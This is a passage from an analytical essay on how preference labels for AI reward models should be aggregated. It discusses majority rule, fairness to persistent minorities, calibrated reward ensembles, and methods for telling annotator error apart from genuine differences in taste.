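The procedural defence has a theorem of its own. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that only majority rule meets four conditions for choosing between two options. Each voter picks A, picks B or expresses no preference, and the rule returns A, B or a tie. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, explains the conditions roughly as follows:

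- Decisiveness: the rule returns one of the three results for every possible set of votes.
- Anonymity: if two voters exchange votes, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if A is winning or tied and one voter moves towards A while nobody else changes, A wins outright.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes for each option matters. If the numbers are equal, switching every vote leaves them equal, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the switch to reverse the result, and only a tie stays the same when reversed. Now suppose the neutral tone wins three votes to two. If one of the three annotators who chose it had no preference, the vote would be tied at two to two. When that annotator then votes for the neutral tone, positive responsiveness makes it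 the winner. Repeating this step proves the same for every larger lead.

Some labelling practices break these conditions. Giving the experts in MultiPref more weight than the crowdworkers would break anonymity. Keeping a company's current tone unless two thirds of annotators want another would break neutrality. A filter like HPSv3's, if it requires 95% of the votes, breaks positive responsiveness, because a vote of 15 to 4 produces no label, and still produces none if one annotator switches to the majority. Each practice may make sense if annotators are reporting on a matter of fact. But an expert's vote deserves extra weight because of what the expert knows, and knowing medicine doesn't make someone's taste in tone count for more.

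None of the four conditions mentions a correct answer, so the theorem applies to matters of taste as well as fact. Endriss (2024) notes in *Voting Rules* that the common voting rules give the same result as simple majority when there are two options. A developer who asks for pairwise comparisons therefore doesn't have to choose between those rules for any single pair.

But as Saunders points out, May's theorem justifies majority rule only if we can also show why a voting rule should meet its conditions. May accepted that a constitution might reasonably break neutrality to protect certain rules from change. The theorem also covers only voting rules that leave nothing to chance.

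### An equal say

Thomas Christiano, whom Saunders cites, regards giving people a vote as part of respecting them as equals. Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, argues that an equal opportunity to influence decisions is part of what makes people social equals, with nobody above anybody else. Kolodny rests the case for democracy on this equality, not on giving people what they want. *Authority, Equality and Democracy* derives an equal distribution of political power from fairness, but warns that "few things become good or desirable only because most people want them".

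Jeremy Waldron argues that people who disagree deeply about justice still have to live under common laws, so they need a fair procedure that they can justify to one another. Estlund objects that this argument may be self-defeating. If a procedure needs a justification that nobody can reasonably object to, and reasonable people disagree about almost everything, then some of them will object to majority rule too. Waldron could reply that a justification can be good enough even if some people can reasonably object to it.

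A more modest argument, which Saunders takes from Richard Vernon, suits matters of taste better. Counting votes records a fact and gives a clear answer, which even the losers have reason to want. They don't have to agree that the majority is right, or even that it has the better taste.

All these arguments assume that a group needs one decision for everybody. A country needs a single set of tax laws, but an AI system can write excitedly to one user and neutrally to another. If users can choose the tone themselves, there is no need for a vote. Voting is more useful when a developer must choose the default, or when the system writes for many readers at once.

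### Do annotators qualify as voters?

The procedural defence also assumes that the people voting are entitled to decide. Coyne's authority model describes how annotators might acquire that entitlement. On this model, an annotator's label gives designers a reason to act because of who the annotator is, whereas on the evidence model it gives them a reason to believe something. If the annotators choose the neutral tone, the designers have a reason to adopt it even if the designers prefer the excited one and already know everything the annotators know.

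Annotators don't have this authority just by being annotators, and Coyne suggests two further conditions. They should be a random or representative sample of the general population, so that together they form a "mini-legislature". The designers must also consent to be bound by the annotators, although this consent is seldom explicit and usually has to be inferred from how the designers set up the role.

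Coyne argues that independent authority is possible even though the designers write the instructions and pay the annotators. Governments sometimes create agencies that work at arm's length from them or even supervise them, and a developer could do the same. Such authority would have limits. A panel could decide what counts as harmful, for instance, but only within the range of reasonable views of harm.

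The two early projects at OpenAI and Anthropic did not try to meet these conditions:

| | Authority model | OpenAI's InstructGPT | Anthropic's 2022 assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | A random or representative sample | About 40 contractors, whom researchers chose partly for agreeing with them | Crowdworkers who wrote well, with about 20 people producing most of the data |
| Annotators who disagree with the designers | Stay in the pool | Applicants below 75% agreement usually failed the screening | Stayed in the pool, though the team banned a few workers for very poor quality |
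| Hard cases | Annotators decide | Researchers answered questions in a chat room | The team kept a channel for discussing them |

Screening annotators for agreement with the developer becomes a problem when the developer presents the result as the public's choice. OpenAI's researchers avoided this by saying openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Coyne calls a mixture of the authority and extension models "flatly inconsistent", because screening for agreement, training on worked examples and overruling annotators all suppress the independence that the annotators' authority requires. He also warns that a developer could appear to shift responsibility for harmful outputs onto annotators while keeping control of the decisions.

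Even a pool with no such screening may have the wrong members. Annotators may never use the system they help to train, whereas citizens live under the laws they vote on. Giving five contractors an equal say does little for the millions of users who had none. A random sample of users would be a better group to choose a default tone, and a sample of the wider public would be better still for outputs that affect other people. Coyne cites a project closer to this idea, Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside body chosen to be representative sets written principles and an AI model applies them to individual answers.

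Coyne would leave tone mainly to the company, so it is a weak case for annotators' authority. He reserves the authority model for questions such as whether the system should take a stance on a disputed election. A company may be sensible to adopt the tone most annotators prefer, but on this view it has no obligation to give them a vote.

### Why vote instead of tossing a coin?

In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund argues that when people have different preferences between two options, "nothing could be fairer" than tossing a coin. If fairness is what matters, a developer could save money by doing that instead of collecting votes. Anyone who still prefers a vote must value something besides fairness.

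Estlund considers the objection that a coin toss might select something nobody wants. He replies that a group could discuss the question first and then choose at random among the options with at least one supporter. If 99 people liked the neutral tone and one liked the excited tone, each tone would have an equal chance, however few people liked it. Fairness alone gives no reason to favour the more popular option. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, also accepts that coin tosses and lots can uphold political equality.

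A rule that declared every vote a tie and settled it with a coin toss would satisfy three of the four conditions in May's theorem (decisiveness, anonymity and neutrality) and fail only positive responsiveness. A defender of majority rule therefore has to explain why additional support for an option should improve its position.

Saunders answers that democracy is about respecting people's agency, which means letting their choices influence the result. A coin toss treats everyone alike but ignores their choices. For matters of taste, a vote can also be justified more simply because it gives more people the tone they like. This justification appeals to results but doesn't require one tone to be correct. Kolodny would not base the case for democracy on satisfying preferences, but doing so is a good aim for a company choosing a default.

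Estlund, by contrast, thinks democratic decisions have authority partly because democratic procedures do better than chance at reaching good decisions, which brings back the assumption that some decisions are better than others. But he is concerned with laws, which the state enforces and citizens may have a duty to obey. A developer needs much less justification to choose a chatbot's tone by vote, because nobody has to obey it.

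### When the same people always lose

Suppose 100 users compare 100 pairs of answers, and the two answers in each pair differ only in tone. The same 60 users always prefer the neutral answer, and the other 40 always prefer the excited one. If all of them vote, the majority label will favor the neutral answer in all 100 pairs, so a model trained on those labels will get no evidence that anyone prefers the excited tone.

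Saunders compares majority rule with lottery voting, in which everyone votes and a randomly drawn ballot decides. Every voter has the same chance of being decisive, so an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Over the 100 comparisons, the results would on average be:

| Procedure | Neutral wins | Excited wins | Share of people who get their way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 | 60% |
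| Lottery voting | 60 | 40 | 52% |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50% |

When the same 60 people outvote the same 40 on every comparison, majority vote satisfies the most people each time but never satisfies the 40. Saunders argues that members of a permanent minority can reasonably reject such a procedure as rigged, since they know before every vote that they will lose. Tossing a coin overcorrects by giving the 40 as much influence as the 60. Lottery voting comes closer to giving each group influence in proportion to its size, but it satisfies fewer people overall than majority vote.

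The objection is much weaker if different people lose each time. If a different 40 people preferred the excited tone each time, everyone would get their way on about 60 of the 100 comparisons. *Complexities of Majority Voting* argues that there are usually several distinct majorities when people vote on more than one issue, which can make majority rule less troubling. People who like an excited tone may be in the majority on length or humour. If people split 60 to 40 on each of five qualities, and the splits were independent, only about 1% of people would be in the minority on all five. But someone who cares mainly about tone gains little from being in the majority on length, and tastes for different qualities may be correlated.

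The result also depends on the number of annotators. If the developer draws a new random panel from these users for each comparison, the neutral tone will win about 60 of the 100 labels with one annotator (the same as in lottery voting), 68 with five, 75 with eleven and 98 with 101. A larger panel removes more errors on the witness reading, but here it removes more of the minority's influence. A fixed panel of three people who like neutrality and two who like excitement would give the neutral tone all 100 labels.

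Saunders thinks majority rule may well be better than lottery voting when majorities shift, and that a lottery suits conflicts of interest better than factual disputes. A lottery would also need safeguards against dangerous options, since a single vote for one could be the ballot drawn. This risk matters when annotators compare two answers about a medicine, but not when they compare two harmless tones.

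### How strongly people feel

Majority rule treats a faint preference and a strong one alike. If three annotators barely notice the difference between two tones but pick the neutral one, it wins even if the other two annotators find it cold and unpleasant. Some political theorists would give more say to people with more at stake, and the same idea could justify giving extra weight to annotators who are the targets of a joke when judging whether it is offensive.

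Ratings can record how strong a preference is. On the scale from −3 to +3 that Wang and colleagues used, three annotators might slightly prefer the neutral answer and give −1, while the other two strongly prefer the excited one and give +3. The mean is +0.6, so the minority wins. But one person's 3 may express no stronger a preference than another's 1, and people who know how the developer combines ratings have a reason to exaggerate. If all five move to the ends of the scale, the mean becomes −0.6, and averaging gives the same result as a majority vote.

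Paid annotators have less reason than citizens to exaggerate their preferences, since they gain little from the outcome. Differences in how they use the rating scale are harder to rule out. Majority rule avoids both problems, but only by ignoring how strong each preference is.

### Rules that preserve a minority's share

The easiest way to keep a record of the minority is to train on the vote share, which here is 0.6 for the neutral tone. In the Bradley-Terry model, that share gives the neutral answer a lead of about 0.4 points, whereas the lead would keep growing if every label marked neutral as the winner. But the neutral answer still scores higher on every comparison, so a language model that learns only to maximise the score will choose it every time.

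Other methods change whose votes count. In "jury learning", which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model learns to predict each annotator's judgments, and the developer chooses which groups should decide a case and in what proportions. Shyam Ramesh and colleagues (2024) give priority during training to the groups the system serves worst. Coyne cites both as examples of the authority model. Both methods can protect a minority that majority vote would ignore, but somebody has to decide which groups matter, and the 40 people who like excitement may have nothing else in common.

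*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* describes a method that requires neither groups nor annotators' identities. It replaces the single reward model with an ensemble of k reward models. Each model j has a weight α_j, and the weights sum to 1. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, the ensemble's support for the first answer is the total weight of the reward models that score it higher:

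$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[r_j(x,y_1)>r_j(x,y_2)]$$

The indicator **1** equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it doesn't. The aim is for this support to match p*, the share of annotators who prefer the first answer. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared gap between the two is at most ε:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p^*)^2\big]\le\varepsilon$$

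For the comparisons of tone, a reward model that favours neutrality, given a weight of 0.6, and one that favours excitement, given a weight of 0.4, would together be perfectly calibrated. A single reward model that always favoured neutrality would have an error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16.

Real preferences are more complicated, and the team proves that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable under standard assumptions, even for a single prompt. But an approximate match requires few models, because the number needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of the number of annotators. In practice, the team trains one reward model at a time on the remaining errors and adds it to the mixture. In its experiments, these ensembles had lower calibration error than the best possible single reward model.

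The developer then uses each reward model to train a separate version of the language model. The developer can show users answers from several versions or merge them into one, let users choose the version that suits them, or draw a version at random according to the weights. The random draw is much like lottery voting, except that it happens when the system answers rather than when the developer makes the label. Letting users choose seems best for tone, since nobody has to accept someone else's taste.

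Vote shares alone don't show whether a permanent minority exists. Suppose 60% of people prefer a neutral tone and 60% prefer short answers. The same 60% might hold both preferences, in which case the other 40% lose both votes. But the same shares could also come from a population where 20% like neutral, short answers, 40% like neutral, long ones and 40% like excited, short ones, so everyone wins at least one vote. The team acknowledges that many populations can produce the same pairwise shares, so it aims to match the shares rather than recover the groups behind them. A developer who wants to know whether the same people keep losing has to record who cast each vote.

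The method's treatment of extreme views raises another problem. The team measures how often a reward model disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, and calls the model an outlier if its disagreement rate is far higher than the lowest rate any reward model could achieve. The team proves that a developer can remove outliers without losing much calibration. But if 90% of people liked neutrality and 10% liked excitement, the reward model for excitement would disagree with annotators nine times as often as the one for neutrality, so a cut-off at five times would remove it. The calibration error would rise only to 0.01, yet the minority, whose taste is unusual but harmless, would again have no influence. Saunders distinguishes unusual views from unjust ones, arguing that the Ku Klux Klan's policies should be kept out of law because they are unjust, whether or not a majority supports them.

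### When people can misjudge what suits them

Votes about personal preferences can still be mistaken in a sense. Someone may pick an excited answer and later find the style tiresome. *What Should the Voter Know* discusses Alvin Goldman's view that voters should ask which candidate would produce better results from their own point of view. On this view, each voter's question has a correct answer, but that answer may differ from voter to voter.

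Some jury theorems permit a compromise between the witness and voter readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes them, as conjectures, to Nicholas Miller (1986) and to List and Spiekermann (2016). Under suitable assumptions about competence and independence, if people vote for what they believe serves their own interest, without necessarily considering the common good, the majority becomes more likely to find what serves most of them as the group grows.

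Let s be the share of people whom the neutral tone serves better, and r the probability that any one of them votes for the tone that suits them. The expected vote share for neutral is

$$v = s\,r+(1-s)(1-r)=\tfrac12+2\left(s-\tfrac12\right)\left(r-\tfrac12\right)$$

With s = 0.6 and r = 0.8, v is 0.56. Mistakes shrink the majority's lead but do not reverse it. If 100 people split this way vote independently, the neutral tone wins about 93% of the time, counting half of the ties. With 1,000 people, it almost always wins. A reliability of 0.8 is at least plausible, because people with a stable preference and that reliability would repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), which is the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

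The result depends on both groups being similarly good at recognising what suits them. Suppose candid replies would serve 60 people better and flattering replies would serve the other 40 better. If people in the first group recognise what suits them 60% of the time and people in the second group 90% of the time, candour receives 36 + 4 = 40 votes and flattery receives 24 + 36 = 60. Flattery wins even though it serves fewer people and both groups vote for what suits them more often than not.

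The encyclopedia describes the collectively correct option as a moving target because it can change as voters join. It is also unknown whether a group does better when its members vote for their own interest or for what they think serves everyone. A developer faces that choice when deciding whether to ask annotators what they like or what most users would like.

A vote that reliably finds what serves most people may not find what is best for the group as a whole. If the neutral tone benefits each of 60 people by one unit and the excited tone benefits each of the other 40 by three, neutral serves more people but excited produces twice the total benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an alternative standard that adds up how good an option is for each person, and suggests that a 2016 theorem by Pivato about maximising total welfare can serve as a jury theorem for it. A drawback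 of adding up benefits is that the mild enjoyment of enough people who like a joke can outweigh the serious hurt it causes a few.

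## How can error be told apart from difference in taste?

Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers, and 70 choose A while 30 choose B. This split could arise because each person wavers and picks A with probability 0.7, or because 70 people always pick A and 30 always pick B. A developer can't distinguish these cases from one round of labels, but can by asking the same people again. Wavering annotators would repeat their choice only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while settled ones would always repeat it.

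Most real groups probably fall somewhere in between. Let q be one person's probability of choosing A. It can differ from person to person, but it averages 0.7. The chance that a randomly chosen person gives the same label twice is then

$$P(\text{same label twice}) = \mathbb{E}\big[q^2+(1-q)^2\big] = 0.58 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

Suppose the labels for a pair of responses split 70–30, and let q be a person's probability of choosing the more popular response. The variance of q is 0 if everyone has the same q and 0.21 if each person always makes the same choice. If 79% of people repeated their choice when asked again, the variance would be 0.105. Half of the variation in the labels would then come from lasting differences between people, and half from individuals wavering.

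### Asking the same people again

A repeat test shows which annotators waver and which are settled, but not whether their choices reflect error or taste. If A and B give different doses of a medicine, the 30 settled annotators who choose B may share a false belief, and an annotator who wavers is probably guessing. If A and B differ only in tone, the 30 have a different taste, and an annotator who wavers may like both tones equally.

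An annotator can give the same label every time and still be wrong. Someone who believes a confidently stated falsehood will choose it every time. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean informative, when the developer meant emotionally supportive, will also label consistently, but they will be answering a different question. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understood the instructions, since this can't be learned from repeated labels.

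The gap between the two rounds also matters, because after an hour people may remember their first choice, and after a year they may have changed their minds. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, say that researchers have no agreed rule for how long to wait. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends repeat labelling as a routine check, but few teams do it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported such a check.

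Even experts can be inconsistent on interpretive tasks. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the task twice, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries stayed fairly stable (kappa between 0.47 and 0.73), but the labels did not (0.17 to 0.29), even though the expert had devised them. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since it would probably have affected the boundaries too. The experiment had only one reader, so it can't show how common this inconsistency is.

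### Four kinds of response

Some people waver because they have no view to report. Ghafouri and colleagues trace this idea to Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions had little connection with the answers they had given months earlier. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer anyway. The team divides annotators' responses into four types:

| Type | What lies behind the response | One person's scores for the same reply (out of 100) | Suggested treatment | Cases |
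|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | "Hi there! How can I help you today?": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A misread task or a lapse of attention | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators | 4 |
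| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Train on it and preserve differences between people | 1 |

The examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies. The team looked for people who had scored nearly the same material twice and counted a gap of at least 15 points as an inconsistency. It found 136 inconsistencies among 683 pairs of scores, or 20%. Only 65 remained when it required the replies to be identical as well as the prompts. In most of the others, people had scored different replies to the same prompt, which is not really inconsistent. Requiring both replies to come from the same model left the 44 cases in the table.

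A check in the appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 55% of 43,933 pairs. This check seems to match pairs by prompt alone, so it may include many more cases where the replies differed.

The 44 cases show that people sometimes give wildly different scores to the same reply. Because the team selected these cases for being inconsistent, they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, and the 57% classed as non-attitudes can't be used to estimate how many labels lack a preference. The team also relied on its own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. It decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so it classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

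These are scores for single replies, but most preference labels compare two. Someone might score two replies 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next, yet prefer the same reply both times. The closest evidence on comparisons comes from the earlier experiment, in which people judged the same pairs again after three days and made the same choice 68% of the time.

### Rewording the question

A developer can also change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the label changes. People choose differently when told of a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate", although the two phrases give the same information. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this effect in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored how harmful requests to an AI system were. They picked seven pairs of similar requests, which up to 100 people had scored, and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent.

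On the equivalent pairs, 71% of people's scores differed by 15 points or less, and 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. On the other four pairs, where the team thought one request was clearly worse, 8% of people scored the milder request as more harmful by over 15 points.

These results depend on whether the "equivalent" requests were equivalent, which a single researcher decided. In one pair, the first request was for the degrees that senior executives at Goldman Sachs commonly hold, and the second was for where its chief executive went to college. The two reactor requests had average scores of 80 and 65, and people may have noticed a real difference between them. If there was none, the wording biased the whole group's scores in one direction, and a larger panel would have reproduced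 the bias.

Swapping the order of two answers is a cleaner test because their content stays the same. An annotator who picks the answer on the left in both orders has shown no preference between them. But picking the same answer both times doesn't show that the label is correct, because a false answer can be convincing in either position.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent annotators affect majority labels. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that much, although the paper's abstract describes the full 13-point gap as a shift caused by filtering.

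The team measured consistency across related requests rather than repeated questions. It sorted requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided how much each person's scores varied within a theme by how much they varied across random sets of requests. A ratio near 1 is supposed to suggest weak or absent preferences. But suppose one annotator gives 90 to every privacy request and 10 to every finance request, while another gives 10 to the mild requests and 90 to the serious ones in both themes. The first gets a ratio of 0 and the second a ratio of about 1, although the second may have read the requests more carefully. This could also explain part of the 13-point gap, since people who treat every request on a sensitive theme as harmful will look both consistent and strict.

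The team simulated majority labels with panels of five, calling a request harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of requests. In the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed with only the less consistent half. If the dataset has 150 requests, 17 is about 11%, and only the two counts together come close to 18.6%. Removing a random half of the annotators would probably change some close verdicts too. The simulation shows that the choice of annotators matters for small panels, but not which verdicts were right.

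One objection the team answers is that a reward model could allow for unreliable annotators with a better statistical model of noise. The team agrees that such models exist but argues that the four types of response need different remedies. For instance, a developer should discard a non-attitude but rewrite a question that annotators misread. This seems right, since a developer can't learn what annotators thought "helpful" meant from any statistical adjustment.

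The team is right that inconsistencies won't average out over many labels if they lean in one direction, but its main evidence of a lean is the disputed 13-point gap. The team also argues that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among people who pass attention checks. It found that age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer couldn't use them to screen annotators in advance.

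The team points out that developers still use human feedback for safety training, personalisation and evaluation. It recommends repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In its example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. It suggests at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random but not to measure consistency precisely. If an annotator would make the same choice 68% of the time in the long run, the rate over 20 repeats could easily be 20 points higher or lower.

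The team concedes that nobody knows how common these problems are in ordinary datasets, or whether removing inconsistent responses would improve a reward model.

### Neither testimony nor a vote

When an annotator has no view, their preference label has no value as testimony, because it is no more likely to be correct than a coin toss. It also has no value as a vote, because it expresses no taste or will that a fair procedure would have reason to count.

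Responses from annotators who don't care which answer wins can still decide the result. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators care about tone and prefer a neutral answer to an excited one by 24 to 16. The other 60 don't care but have to choose. If they choose at random, the neutral answer still wins about 85% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. If the excited answer is shown first and 70% of them pick whichever answer comes first, the excited answer wins by about 58 votes to 42.

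A preference can be real even if the labeler formed it on the spot. Few people have an opinion about two answers before reading them, and people can judge well what they have just read. Someone may learn that they dislike an excited tone only by reading an answer written that way. The label becomes doubtful if it would change with the order of the answers or some other irrelevant detail.

Developers could let annotators say they have no preference. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, survey results shift dramatically when people can answer "I don't know". The HelpSteer3 scale had no zero, so an annotator with no preference still had to favor one response.

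### Asking for reasons

A written reason can show what kind of disagreement a developer is dealing with. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of problems in labels, and an annotator's explanation could reveal four of them:

- **Error:** "I missed the second paragraph."
- **Ambiguity** in the instructions: "I thought 'helpful' meant kind."
- **Impossibility**, when the material doesn't contain enough information: "Neither answer gives a source for the dose."
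- **Subjectivity:** "I prefer a warmer tone."

The fifth is identity, where the label comes from the wrong kind of annotator, such as an AI system used as a substitute for human taste, which can also write a plausible reason for its label. The distinction between error and taste affects how developers treat workers. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of managers who treated low agreement as error, rejected many annotators' work and refused to pay them, although the task itself probably caused the disagreement.

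In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used annotators' reasons to separate errors from legitimate variation. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the same four people read all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each made sense for its label. The team counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

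In one pair, the first sentence said that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second said that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither" because the text gives no maximum price, and all four later accepted their reasons. A third annotator thought the second sentence followed from the first, but all four, including the third, later rejected the reason given for that label. The fourth saw a contradiction because the text mentions cents and not dollars. That annotator later rejected this reason, but two of the other three accepted it.

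Overall, annotators still accepted 89% of their reasons when they reviewed them, and 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors by the team's definition. Agreement, on a measure similar to kappa, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the team removed labels whose annotators had rejected their own reasons. Each pair of sentences still had 1.5 acceptable labels on average. So some of the disagreement was error, but much of it remained after the review. The team had deliberately chosen sentences that people disagreed about, so the share of disagreement due to error may be different in ordinary data.

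Agreement rose further, to 0.69, when the team instead kept a label only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted the reasons given for it. But this amounts to a majority vote on reasons, which can remove a sound interpretation that most annotators missed. Reading everyone else's reasons may also have changed annotators' minds.

For preference labels, this test would work best on slips and misreadings. It can't show that a taste is mistaken, because "I like the friendly tone" is a good reason for choosing a friendly answer. It also misses shared false beliefs, because annotators who all think a wrong dose is correct will accept one another's reasons.

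### Consulting an expert

According to Weber-Genzel and colleagues, annotators usually discuss disputed labels until they agree, and any label they change counts as an error. This assumes that each item has one right label, as does asking an expert to decide.

A better test would show annotators the expert's evidence without saying who was right. In the rice example, a developer could give food-safety guidance to the two people who chose the long answer. Someone who replies "I didn't know that" made an error, while someone who replies "I knew that, but this answer is friendlier" was using a different standard. Some people might still change their label out of deference, so their explanation is more informative than the change.

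### Looking for stable groups

Comparing each person's labels across items can also help. Suppose the same 100 people split 70 to 30 on each of two comparisons of tone. About nine people would be in the minority both times if the minority votes were independent errors, whereas all 30 would be if the votes came from a settled taste.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* applies a more elaborate version of this idea to the VariErr data. It estimates how much whether a reason was accepted depended on the sentences, the person judging it, the person who wrote it, and the pairing of judge and writer. If most of the variation comes from the sentences, people are probably looking for the same answer and finding some items hard. If most comes from the judges, writers, or pairings, people may have different answers in mind.

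A judge one standard deviation more lenient than average had 2.9 times the usual odds of accepting a reason. An equivalent difference in how easy the item was multiplied the odds by 2.6, and one in how well the judge and writer were matched multiplied them by 1.6. The paper concludes that the data fit individual truths better than a single shared one. That seems too strong, because the items mattered almost as much as the judges, there were only four judges, and a strict judge may not have a different answer in mind. The paper also warns that two people may agree because they learned from the same examples or because both are experts, so a stable minority could be the only annotators who know the subject.

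*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) is a statistical model that uses known groups of annotators to separate careless labels from real differences of opinion. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it estimates each annotator's reliability, but it allows each group to have its own correct label for each item. In the model, annotators either give their group's label or, when careless, give one that doesn't depend on the item.

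A test of NUTMEG used simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels on each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, the older methods made more mistakes about the minority's view, while NUTMEG recovered most of it. Its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model without groups. But the test favoured NUTMEG, because the simulation shared its assumption that careful members of a group always agree.

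Recovering a small group's view takes many more labels per item. With five labels per item, the model recovered the view of a group that made up 30% of annotators with 92% accuracy. For a group of 10%, it would have needed more than 15 labels per item to reach the same accuracy. If a developer assigns annotators at random, 59% of items with five labels will have none from the 10% group.

On real data, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted different groups' judgments of politeness better than classifiers trained on majority labels did, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. Demographic groups may be too crude for some tasks. *Who and What?* (2026) finds that much of the variation in labels may come from how individuals respond to particular items, more than from annotators' characteristics alone. In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Pandita and colleagues avoid groups and use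 a language model to assess whether each annotator's labels are consistent with one another, so that sincere dissenters aren't mistaken for careless workers.

None of these methods can tell a group's taste from a mistake its members share. If everyone in a group trusts answers with long lists of references, NUTMEG will treat the labels produced by that habit as correct for the group.

### What filtering for agreement removes

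Developers who can't tell error from taste often keep only the comparisons on which annotators agree. Gooding and Mansoor tested this practice by training reward models for summaries on 2,000 comparisons each, chosen for high agreement, for low agreement, at random, or to cover the range of agreement in the original data. The model trained on low-agreement comparisons was the least accurate on new comparisons, which suggests that many of those labels were noise or that the summaries were nearly equal in quality. But the model trained on the full range was the most accurate, ahead of the one trained on high agreement.

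The two models' scores also tracked different qualities. The high-agreement model's scores were closer to experts' ratings of factual consistency, with a rank correlation of 0.75 against 0.35 for the full-range model. The full-range model did better on whether a summary had selected the important content (0.74 against 0.51). Annotators may find it easier to agree about facts than about what matters in a text. If so, filtering for agreement removes many of the comparisons from which a reward model could learn what content is important.

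## Does the theorem still apply when a reward model pools single labels?

Most comparisons in bulk training data have only one label, so there is no disagreement to interpret. Any voting happens inside the reward model, where labels on similar comparisons can outweigh one another.

### Borrowing votes from similar comparisons

Suppose a dataset contains 101 comparisons of answers about medicines, each judged by a different annotator with a 60% chance of being right. In every pair, only one answer includes advice to check the leaflet, and it is always the better one. If the reward model can detect this advice, the labels amount to 101 votes on one question, whether the advice makes an answer better. Condorcet's formula gives the majority a 97.9% chance of being right. If it is right, a reward model that learns the majority view will rank all 101 pairs correctly, including the 40 or so with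 wrong labels.

When a reward model pools single labels, the theorem needs two more premises. The pooled comparisons must have similar criteria for a correct answer, and the reward model's errors must not be correlated with the annotators' errors.

The likeness premise would fail if, for example, annotators were right 80% of the time but the advice about the leaflet belonged to the better answer in only 70% of pairs. About 62% of labels would then favour the advice (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A reward model that used only this feature would always favour the advice, so it would be right on 70% of pairs, compared with 80% for the labels it learned from. Real reward models use many features, so the loss of accuracy should usually be smaller, but the developer doesn't choose which comparisons the model treats as alike.

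The premise about errors fails if a confident tone sometimes misleads annotators and tone is easier for the reward model to detect than accuracy. The model may then reward confidence even on pairs where annotators would have noticed the mistake. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models favoured jargon and vague statements more than people did. AI evaluators were skewed about 75–85% towards flattering responses, compared with about 50% for people.

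The labels a reward model pools may also come from very few people. When roughly 20 workers supply 80% of the data, as in Anthropic's early project, one worker's habit can be repeated across thousands of labels.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) gives conditions under which pooling works very well. It represents each item as a list of numbers and assumes that the same weighted sum determines the correct label for every item. Annotators err independently, and less often when the sum is far from zero. For n items with m labels each, the variance of the estimated weights then shrinks in proportion to 1/(nm). Only the total number of labels matters, so 30,000 comparisons judged once give as precise an estimate as 10,000 judged three times. But the model also assumes conditional competence, meaning that every annotator is more likely to be right than wrong on every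 item, and misleading comparisons violate this assumption.

### Finding the most likely ranking

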